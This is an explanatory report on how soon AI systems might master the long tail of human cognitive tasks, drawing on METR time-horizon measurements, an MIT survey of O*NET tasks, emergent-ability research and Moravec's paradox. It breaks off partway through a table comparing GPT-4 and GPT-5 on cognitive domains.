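# How soon AI might cover the long tail of human cognitive tasks, and what forecasts have assumed

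## What is the long tail of cognitive tasks, and what would count as covering it?

Human thinking work consists of a very large number of separate tasks, from checking an invoice to deciding whether a sick child needs a doctor. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in text), now do many of these tasks well but do others badly or hardly at all. The long tail of cognitive tasks consists of the many tasks, often rare, unrecorded or hard to test, that remain after AI has mastered the common and easily measured ones. Some forecasters expect AI to master the remaining tasks more or less together within a few years, while others expect it to master one group after another over decades.

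Part of the disagreement is about words. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. A date for such a system means little without some idea of what people do. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from Second Thoughts, draws on a discussion among AI developers, investors and an economist. Its central complaint is that nobody in the field has bothered to find out what people do.

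### Tasks and their tail

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) counts any part of a workflow as a cognitive task if a person could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it. This includes nearly all office work and a good deal of manual work. When a plumber looks at a tangle of pipes and works out which one is leaking, both steps count, but turning the wrench does not.

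METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines a task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complicated program is a single long task when each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the previous one.

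Common cognitive tasks include summarising a report, translating an email and writing a short program. Large numbers of people do them, the results survive as text that a model can learn from, and a reader can check the output quickly. Tasks in the tail lack at least one of these advantages. Working out from a Victorian deed which neighbour must repair a shared wall is rare. Planning a child's summer, one of the examples from Second Thoughts, means reconciling camp dates, age limits, the child's interests and the holidays of several other families, and only the family can judge the result, some months later. Second Thoughts also describes a support specialist at a software company who has to decide when to stop trying, whom to ask for help and exactly what to ask. Specialists do this every working day but hardly ever write down how, so even one of the most frequent tasks in working life can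 belong to the tail if it leaves no record.

The nearest thing to an official list is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In release 31.0, which *What's New?* dates to August 2026, the *Task Statements* file has 18,838 rows, each tied to exactly one occupation, or roughly twenty tasks per occupation. O\*NET labels a task "core" if it scores at least 67% for relevance and at least 3.0 for average importance, and "supplemental" otherwise. The list keeps growing. A separate file, *Emerging Tasks*, holds 338 new or revised entries, which analysts draw from sources such as surveyed workers, professional associations and research into new technology. O\*NET leaves out unpaid work like the summer planning, and one task description can cover many different situations.

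### Four choices behind "human-level"

Coverage is the share of human cognitive tasks that AI can do at a stated standard. Measuring it requires deciding which tasks to count, how to weight them, how good the work must be, and how close to complete the coverage must be.

An economist might count the entries in O\*NET, or only the jobs that people can do remotely, while a psychologist might count abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides cognition into ten domains, including working memory, visual processing and on-the-spot reasoning, and tests each with material adapted from human psychological tests. The paper describes this as a measure of "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI, because it leaves out the specialised know-how that makes work valuable and does not directly predict automation. Since AI systems have uneven abilities (usually called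 jaggedness), the same system can rate quite differently on a count of abilities than on a count of jobs.

The weights given to tasks matter as much as the list of tasks. A plain count gives a task that millions of people do daily the same weight as one that a few hundred specialists do once a year. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten domains 10%. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and he fixes the year because the economy keeps adding tasks. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people performed in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. Tractors and calculators still did not come close to doing everything, because people moved on to tasks that were not on the old list.

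Whether AI covers a task also depends on the standard of work required. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers rate AI output on a nine-point scale according to how a manager would receive it. A 7 means the output is minimally sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than that. Other schemes use percentiles. In the version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes the "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues as putting depth of performance on one axis and breadth across tasks on another. This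 separation is sensible because a chess program can perform at the virtuoso level but cover only one task.

Published definitions combine these choices in different ways. The table takes its wording for the OpenAI, Müller and Bostrom, and "top-human-expert-dominating AI" definitions from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and its human authors checked it.

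| Definition | What counts | Standard of work | How much of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | economically valuable work | human level or above | most |
| Müller and Bostrom | human professions | a typical human | most |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | cognitive tasks | the best human professionals | virtually all |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten cognitive domains | a well-educated adult | 100% |
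| Davidson | cognitive tasks, by 2020 value | a human professional | about 100% |

The last column concerns the tail. A system that met the standard on 90% of O\*NET's tasks would leave about 1,880 undone, and one that met it on 99% would leave about 190. A definition that requires "most" tasks can be met with thousands still undone, whereas the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, for instance, require every task.

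A definition of coverage also has to specify how often the system must succeed on a task before the task counts as covered. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measurements, observes that some tasks are worth automating only above 98% success, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Such high reliability is also difficult to measure. To measure 99% success, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, a perfect system would score 98% and appear to miss the 99% threshold at every length.

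### Two systems with the same average

Suppose there are 1,000 cognitive tasks. System A succeeds 90% of the time on every one of them. System B always succeeds on 900 of them and always fails on the other 100. If each system tries each task once, the expected number of successes is 900 for both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks with at least 50% success | 1,000 | 900 |
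| Tasks with at least 98% success | 0 | 900 |
| Tasks still undone after three tries at each | about 1 | 100 |

Which system covers more tasks depends on the success rate required. At 50%, A covers every task and B leaves a tail of 100 uncovered. At 98%, A covers no tasks.

The bottom row assumes that A's failures are independent of each other and that somebody can recognise a failure. Under those conditions, a second try cuts A's failures from 10% to 1%, and a third to 0.1%. Without a reliable check, any of A's answers might be wrong, so a person has to look at all 1,000. Another try never helps B, but if people know which 100 tasks it fails, they can do those themselves and don't need to check the rest.

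Suppose the tasks are grouped into 50 jobs of twenty tasks each. A has about a 12% chance of completing all twenty tasks in any given job without an error (0.9 to the twentieth power). B's results depend on how its 100 failures are distributed. If they fill five jobs, B can complete the other 45. If they are spread evenly, two to a job, B can't complete any, although its average is the same.

Real systems mix the two patterns, and METR places its own test results somewhere between them. The distinction still matters for any forecast, because A has to become more reliable at what it already does, while B has to acquire abilities it lacks.

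### Being able to do a task and being deployed to do it

Coverage means that a system is capable of doing the work, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Davidson uses a definition between capability and deployment. He says AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could make them within a year if they treated it as a priority. AI can readily *automate* the task only if there is also enough computing power to run copies in place of all the people who now do it. A laboratory demonstration alone would not satisfy either definition, but neither requires that any organisation has actually adopted the AI.

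AI may be able to do a task long before people use it for that task. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects ordinary delays in adopting new technology, resistance from workers and organisations that stand to lose, and caution about handing over decisions. Some work may stay with people however good the machines become; Second Thoughts mentions clients who would rather talk to a human therapist. Forecasters who ignore the difference between capability and use can end up arguing even when their forecasts are compatible. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, who could both be right.

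### How researchers measure progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring them. A system's success rate is how often it completes a task acceptably, or how often it completes the tasks in a benchmark when researchers average over the set. The two systems above show why these are different quantities.

Percentages are awkward near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the failures, while going from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of them, yet the gains look about the same size. Several studies therefore work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

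log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, 99% about 4.6 and 99.9% about 6.9, so each additional nine adds roughly the same amount. A 100% success rate has infinite log-odds, so a system whose log-odds rise at a steady pace will pass 90%, 99% and 99.9% in turn but never reach 100%. This is a good reason to be wary of definitions that require 100%.

METR's time horizon ties success to the length of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time that humans typically take over tasks which an AI model completes with 50% success. The hours are human hours. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes, and the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for two hours. To find the horizon, researchers fit a curve to the results, commonly of this form:

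log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

Here α sets the overall level of performance, and the success-duration slope, β, which is normally negative, describes how much success falls with each tenfold increase in task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero, and the shorter 80% horizon is the length at which it equals about 1.4. Neither horizon covers all thinking work, because METR mainly uses software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people it times also approach each task like new contractors, without an established employee's background knowledge.

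Effective compute measures the computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, because better algorithms get more out of each arithmetical operation. Davidson calculates it by multiplying the quality of the algorithms by the number of operations a dollar buys and by the dollars spent, so doubling all three raises effective compute eightfold. The measure rests on the strong assumption that enough computation with known methods would eventually produce AI that can do the tasks, and that new ideas only reduce the computation needed.

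### In sequence or together

Mertens and colleagues describe two extremes of how AI might spread over tasks. In "crashing waves", abilities jump abruptly across a narrow set of tasks, while in "rising tides", they improve continuously and broadly. The two differ in the slope β, which describes how steeply the log-odds of success fall as tasks get longer. For example, two hypothetical systems might both improve from a 50% horizon of one hour to one of ten hours, but a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 4 for the first system and 0.4 for the second.

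| Human time for the task | Steep slope: before → after | Flat slope: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% → over 99.9% | 60% → 69% |
| 1 hour | 50% → 98% | 50% → 60% |
| 10 hours | 2% → 50% | 40% → 50% |
| 100 hours | 0.03% → 2% | 31% → 40% |

The horizon grew tenfold in both cases. With the steep slope, the tool went from useless to working half the time for people who do ten-hour tasks, but barely changed for people who do hundred-hour tasks. With the flat slope, it improved by about ten percentage points for everyone, and every task was partly but not fully covered.

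One common argument for the steep picture is that errors accumulate. If each step of a task depends on the one before and succeeds 99% of the time, a hundred-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a thousand-step task almost never does. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the thousand-step task also succeeds 37% of the time. The argument is weaker where a worker, human or machine, can notice a mistake and go back to fix it.

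Tasks can be ordered by kind as well as by length. AI could master written work early and work that depends on sight or long familiarity with a workplace late, yet its improvement within each kind might be perfectly smooth. Whether progress is abrupt or gradual also doesn't determine how fast it is. Sudden advances every few months would cover the tail sooner than gradual improvement over thirty years.

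## Do gains arrive across many tasks at once, or one group of tasks at a time?

A company builds a language model by training a single network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, so anything that improves the predictions, such as more computation or a better network design, can help with every subject in that text. Skills may also transfer between subjects. A model that has learned to follow who owes what to whom in a novel can probably use part of that skill on a set of accounts. On this reasoning, one advance should improve performance on many tasks at once.

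Later training is more selective. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score, which is easiest when the work takes little effort to score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same field. Mathematics and programming are easier to score than pastoral care, so this kind of training could improve performance on one group of tasks without improving it on another.

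### A common factor in benchmark scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as a single general factor. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in AI by calculating the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. If this average captures most of the difference, scores on the benchmarks largely rise and fall together.

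Gains arrive across many tasks at once. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) covers 77 openly available models from 21 families and finds that a few components account for most of the variation in their scores. The first is close to an overall average, the second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for recent frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites Ilić and Gignac's figure of 66% for 591 models.

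The higher percentages should be discounted somewhat. With only five benchmarks, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. The 79.4% and 90% figures also come from principal component analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that this method treats all variation as shared, so it does not allow for measurement error or for skills specific to one benchmark. Still, the 75% figure comes from a method that does allow for both, and it is not much lower.

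A common factor describes how models rank, not how close they are to mastering a task. If three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on one benchmark and 2%, 3% and 4% on another, the scores are perfectly correlated, but all three models still fail almost all of the second benchmark. A common factor also doesn't show that practice on one task helps with another, because a developer with a larger budget can improve its model at everything without any such transfer.

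The factor is least informative about tasks that nobody has tested or that every model fails. If every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so they contribute nothing to the factor. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) placed tasks from several benchmarks on one scale of difficulty. On METR's tasks, where the scale could be checked, it worked well, and difficulty rose in step with the logarithm of human working time, with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit). But in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the paper dropped every task that no model had solved, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. This was statistically sound, but it removed the tasks that matter for the long tail.

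Some of the tasks that researchers do test are also exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. The researchers who reported the 75% figure see the strength of their factor partly as a reason to criticize benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

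METR used nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software to estimate time horizons and their growth rates in several fields as of mid-2025. Science questions, contest mathematics and software had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

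A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the lagging field would reach the leading field's current level in just under two years, which agrees with METR's estimate of the lag. At 20 months per doubling, it would take more than nine years. Tasks can therefore improve at the same time but become usable years apart. METR's comparison included only one field with very short horizons, so METR could not tell whether lagging fields usually catch up or stall.

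METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* scored tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length but, at least within software, improved on both at similar rates.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Correlations between benchmarks don't show how a model gets better at any single task. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that appeared abruptly as models grew, with scores no better than chance below a certain size and far better above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks among the examples. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such jumps are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models. If the pattern is common, a tail task on which every model scores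 zero might be solved after one more training run or not for decades.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of how researchers score answers. If a ten-word answer counts only when every word is right, and errors are independent, a model that gets each word right 50% of the time gives a perfect answer 0.1% of the time. At 80% per word, it does so 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Steady improvement in the skill therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

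*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested nineteen models on multi-step reasoning. Scores stayed near zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then climbed sharply. The researchers fitted a trend to all but the top five models and used it to predict how those five would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only at the last, which in one part of the test was simple division. Division is unlikely to be an ability that models gain suddenly, so the researchers suggest that errors had been accumulating across the steps.

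The choice of score doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on two sets of exam questions. It recorded the share of right answers, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities. All three measures began to improve only once the model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even though the last two change smoothly and so should have removed an artefact of scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews another explanation, from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed abilities to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

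An account number with nine of its ten digits right is useless to someone who needs it, so a jump in perfect answers is a real jump in usefulness even if the underlying skill grew steadily. The dispute matters more to forecasters, because a smooth measure of that skill can show when AI is close to being able to do a task, but nobody is tracking such a measure for most tasks in the tail.

### The MIT study of 6,648 work tasks

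Most of these tests have fixed answers, but much office work does not. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, asked workers instead. They began with 18,786 task descriptions from O\*NET and used GPT-4 to estimate how much time a text-only language model could save a worker on each task. They kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) with an estimated saving of more than 10%. They then used GPT-5 to write up to six realistic examples of each task, each limited to about 150 words and containing all the information needed.

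The July 2026 version of the paper covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example. The evaluators were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation, and the researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers. About 43% of the data initially collected failed quality checks, so the team replaced it. The final dataset has 60,845 ratings on the nine-point scale, where 7 means usable without edits.

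In one five-minute example, the task is to write three restaurant bills by hand after the till system has failed. A weak answer missed the half-price offer on a $12 plate of calamari and charged the two parties sharing it $6 each. In a week-long example, the task is to produce a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 (the level of an average worker) and 27% scored 9. The researchers then fitted the logistic curve, with the following result for scores of 7 or more:

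log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

This gives success rates of about 68% for a ten-minute task, 62% for one of 100 minutes and 55% for one of 1,000 minutes. Around the average, a tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate by 6.6 percentage points. The slope stayed between −0.17 and −0.25 when the researchers controlled for the evaluators' backgrounds, for the model and for the occupation. These results fit gains across many tasks at once (a "rising tide") much better than gains in one group of tasks at a time (a "crashing wave").

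The study also has separate estimates for 22 job families, eight of which appear below.

| Job family | Success rate (score of 7 or more) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | −0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
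| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Legal | 49.8% | 0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Of the 22 job families, legal work has the lowest success rate and repair work the highest, though the sample includes only tasks a model can do in writing, not the repairs themselves. In half of the families, task length has no statistically detectable effect on success. Success rates across the families lie within 20 percentage points of one another, and newer models improved on older ones by broadly similar amounts in nearly all of them. This is the study's best evidence that gains within text-based work do not arrive one occupation at a time.

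In this study's sample, larger model size helped more with short tasks than long ones, while other changes developers made from year to year helped about equally with both. According to its regressions, having more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) adds about 0.47 to the log-odds of success on a five-minute task, but only 0.22 on a task that takes a 40-hour week. Being released in 2025 rather than earlier adds about 0.36 to 0.38 at either length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine short ones.

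A flat slope does not show whether individual tasks improve gradually or suddenly. If 1,000 tasks each flipped overnight from constant failure to constant success, on dates unrelated to their length, the average would rise smoothly and the slope would be flat, yet every worker would experience a sudden change. Length is a poor guide to success in the MIT data, where including it improves the fit of the curve by only about half of one per cent. The study is therefore strong evidence against a wave of gains that moves from short tasks to long ones.

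### Why METR's slope is so much steeper

When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same equation to METR's data, they obtained a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. METR's own figure is steeper still, averaging 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about −2.0 per tenfold increase. METR fits a separate curve to each model, and the difference probably arises because pooling strong and weak models makes the drop look more gradual. The steeper figure also agrees with METR's finding that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies a slope between −1.8 and −2.3.

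Starting from a task with 60% success, here is what each slope implies for a task ten times as long.

| Slope | Success on a task ten times longer |
|---|---|
| −0.27 (MIT survey) | 53% |
| −1.08 (METR's data, MIT's fit) | 34% |
| −2.0 (METR's average for single models) | 17% |

METR's suite includes tasks that take a person a few seconds, which the MIT sample lacks, and these could have made METR's curve look steep. METR's researchers noticed a jump in success between their set of tasks under a minute and the longer ones. But when the MIT team removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only flattened from −1.08 to −0.99.

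Errors in the reported working times could also have flattened the MIT curve, since evaluators estimated the times, whereas METR mostly timed people at work. The MIT team found in simulations that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27, which they consider implausible. An error that large is perhaps less implausible than it sounds, because METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same software problems. However, that was a consistent gap between two groups, and the simulation concerns random error. If the true slope is nearer −2.0, the errors would have to be even larger.

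Careless ratings could flatten a slope of −1.08 around the 60% mark to −0.27 only if roughly three-quarters of all ratings were in effect coin tosses. If a third were, the slope would shrink only to about −0.7. Pooling the models doesn't explain the MIT result either, because the separate curves for each of the 41 models are, with few exceptions, no steeper than the combined one.

The remaining explanation, which the MIT team prefers, is that the tasks themselves differ. METR's tasks are mostly technical problems with one checkable outcome, whereas the survey's are open-ended. The paper links this difference to the accumulation of errors: the slope depends on how quickly the number of critical steps, which must all go right, grows with the length of the task. If a software task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps, then a slope a quarter as steep implies, other things being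 equal, that a survey task ten times as long has only 1.8 times as many.

METR's comparison of fields supports this. Success fell steeply with task length on programming contests, but on questions about videos it hardly depended on the video's length. METR suspects that a question about an hour of video needs no more steps than a question about two minutes.

The survey's format may also have flattened the slope. Every example had to fit into about 150 words and every answer into 700, whether the work takes a person five minutes or a week. Describing a leadership programme in 700 words leaves far less room for error than running one. Mertens and colleagues argue that the cap, if it mattered, would have hurt long tasks most and made the slope steeper, and they note that 84% of answers were under 600 words. But answers would also be short if the examples asked for outlines. Some of the flatness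 probably comes from the open-ended nature of the work and some from compressing long jobs into short ones, and the survey data cannot separate the two.

When estimating time horizons, METR sets aside a benchmark if, for most models, the slope of the curve relating success to task length is below 0.25 per doubling of length. The MIT slope is 0.08. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task their models can do doubles every 2.7 months, which appears faster than METR's seven. They warn against relying on this figure because, on a nearly flat curve, a tiny rise in success corresponds to a very large increase in length. They prefer to track the success rate at a fixed length.

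### How long the last few per cent would take

Progress in the survey was fast when measured by success rate. The best models went from 60% on 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Their log-odds of success rose from 0.41 to 0.85 in those five quarters, or about 0.35 a year. The study's regression, which uses all the frontier models and all task lengths, gives 0.41 a year.

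Mertens and colleagues project this pace by adding the same amount to the log-odds of success each year. They estimate that by 2030, frontier models will produce minimally sufficient work 88% to 97% of the time on most tasks in the survey, depending on task length. The estimates are 85% to 96% for work that meets an average worker's standard and 78% to 91% for work that exceeds it. Near-perfect success at the average worker's standard might come by 2035. They treat these projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

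At a constant rate on the log-odds scale, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%. The table gives the time at each of the survey's two rates, and at the two rates implied by METR's average slope if the horizon doubles every seven months or every four months.

| Rise in success on a given task | MIT, 0.35 a year | MIT, 0.41 a year | METR, doubling in 7 months (1.0 a year) | METR, doubling in 4 months (1.8 a year) |
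|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 6.2 years | 5.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 90% to 99% | 6.8 years | 5.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% to 99.9% | 6.5 years | 5.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |

The MIT survey has the shorter doubling time, but a given task in METR's suite becomes reliable several times faster. A forecaster who thinks the long tail will behave like software tasks will expect AI to cover it in a few years, while one who thinks it will behave like the survey's tasks will expect that to take a decade or more. At the survey's two rates, a task with a 70% success rate in late 2025 would reach 98% in about 2033 or 2034. METR thinks some work isn't worth automating below that level.

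These figures also depend on the shape of the curve near 100% success, where neither study has much data. The survey's failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On a logistic curve, the halving time shrinks as success rises, to about 1.7 years near 100%. If the halving time stayed at 2.5 years, moving from 90% to 99% success would take 8.3 years rather than 5.8. Mertens and colleagues tried a different curve and got similar projections for 2030, but they acknowledge that other curves could give materially different dates for reaching success rates near 100%.

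METR's estimates are no more certain. METR (2026) cut its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% after correcting a single modelling mistake. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* presents four reasonable statistical models that fit METR's results about equally well but make very different predictions, which is a problem for any forecast that extrapolates time horizons.

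### The tasks that the survey left out

The 88% to 97% figures apply only to tasks that had passed several filters. GPT-4's screening removed 7,018 of the 18,786 O\*NET tasks. Many of these are physical, such as repairing equipment by hand. But GPT-4 was also instructed to give the lowest rating to work that depends on meeting people in person or on tacit knowledge, meaning expertise that is hard to put into words. Work that relies on such unrecorded expertise is a large part of the tail.

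GPT-5 then checked that a text-only model could complete each example and that nothing essential was missing from it, and rewrote those that failed. This changed some tasks considerably. For the O\*NET task of helping students who need extra support outside class, the model only has to outline a 30-minute session, and for training people to use a computer system, it only has to write a session plan. It never has to notice that a student is confused. Because every example is complete, the sample also doesn't test whether a model can work out what information is missing and whom to ask for it, as a support specialist must. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the design excludes work with files and software, as well as long exchanges with other people, and they do not claim rapid automation of all human work.

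The filters may also have excluded some easy tasks. GPT-4, an old model by 2026, was judging what a text-only system could do. Newer models that handle images, software and long documents may be able to do some of the tasks it rejected. Models released after August 2025 may also do better on the tasks it kept.

If AI reached 97% success on the 62.6% of O\*NET tasks that passed the first screening and failed at all the others, its average success rate over the whole list would be 61%. The average for cognitive tasks alone would be higher, because much of the rejected work is manual, but the survey contains no estimate of how much higher.

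## Why might the last tasks take much longer than the first?

The projections from the MIT survey assume that AI will improve at the tasks it has yet to master about as fast as it improved at the earliest ones. That could be too optimistic. Developers may have begun with tasks that happen to suit language models. The remaining tasks may depend on skills that evolved over a far longer time, have too few examples to learn from, or require abilities that the models lack.

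### Moravec's paradox

Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but they can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at finding the cats until the 2010s. Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning is easy to program, while perception and movement are hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that natural selection has had much longer to improve sight and movement than algebra, so engineers should find the older skills harder to reproduce.

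In an essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Ege Erdil argues that the age of a skill can't be the whole explanation. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His own version starts from the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome holds well under one gigabyte, so genes can't specify the strength of each connection. They can specify only the brain's general design and learning rules, and each child has to do the learning again.

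Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person turns 30 after about a billion seconds, by which time the brain has performed 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems already use at least that much computation in training, and far more data than a person gets. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's at everything, they would be superhuman at everything. Since they aren't, the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks. Erdil expects these to be old tasks at which better performance greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving offspring. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication doesn't, because being good at it helped an animal little when its companions were bad at it. Neither does abstract reasoning, which is too recent.

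Strong selection for an ability also leaves people with similar levels of it. Nearly everyone can cross a crowded room without a collision, while the best mathematicians are vastly better than the average person. Because people judge difficulty by comparing themselves with the best, they think mathematics is hard and crossing a room is easy. Erdil infers, as a rule of thumb, that the wider the gap between typical and outstanding people after equal practice, the sooner AI should automate a task. He expects AI to automate software engineering, the abstract parts of research, novel writing, music and much of senior management relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late.

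If Erdil is right, most of the tail of office work shouldn't be especially hard for AI, because skills like interpreting Victorian deeds are too recent for evolution to have refined them. Moravec's paradox applies to the perceptual part of the tail, such as finding the leaking pipe or noticing that a student is confused. Even there, it implies an order but no dates, because enough data can make up for a worse algorithm, as happened with photographs. Part of the reasoning also runs backwards, inferring that evolution must have perfected a skill because AI is bad at it. Erdil calls the picture speculative.

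### Scarce examples and slow feedback

Some tasks leave much more data than others. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, but managers rarely write down why they made a decision, let alone what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Erdil expects the shortage of data to be especially severe in management. He thinks developers can probably get around it in research by paying people to produce examples and by generating artificial ones.

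Slow feedback may also be an obstacle. Someone balancing a broom on one hand learns within a second whether a movement worked, but someone running a company may wait months or years to learn whether a decision did. According to the "horizon length" hypothesis, an AI needs more computation to learn a task when feedback takes longer to arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disputed how much this matters in a 2023 written dialogue moderated by Habryka. He thought developers could train mostly on very short tasks and add a small number of long ones at the end, perhaps 100 trillion predictions of the next moment and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (eleven and a half days) each. At that upper limit, the long tasks alone would add up to about three million years of experience. His plan is feasible only if many copies practise at once and much faster than people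 work, or if far fewer long tasks are enough.

Having few cases to learn from probably hinders AI more than waiting a long time for results. If 10,000 companies let an AI choose their suppliers, there will be 10,000 results to learn from a year later. Disputes over Victorian shared walls might produce a few dozen in that time, and neighbours who settle informally leave no record.

The best reply to the argument about scarce data is that an AI may not need examples of the particular task. A trainee solicitor can handle her first dispute over a wall by combining general property law with the deed. A model could do the same if it were good at learning the particulars of a case from a few documents. The argument therefore depends largely on how well AI can learn on the job.

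### Memory and learning on the job

A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after training, but it can still learn from the text it is given, which is called in-context learning. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued in the 2023 dialogue that early demonstrations had exaggerated this ability. Researchers would show GPT-3 a few English sentences with French translations, and it would translate the next one. The model had already learned both languages in training and picked up from the examples only that the task was translation. People can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah, and Cotra thought the models had nothing like that ability to apply old skills to new kinds of task.

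The ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues measures several of these abilities separately. Each domain is worth ten points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
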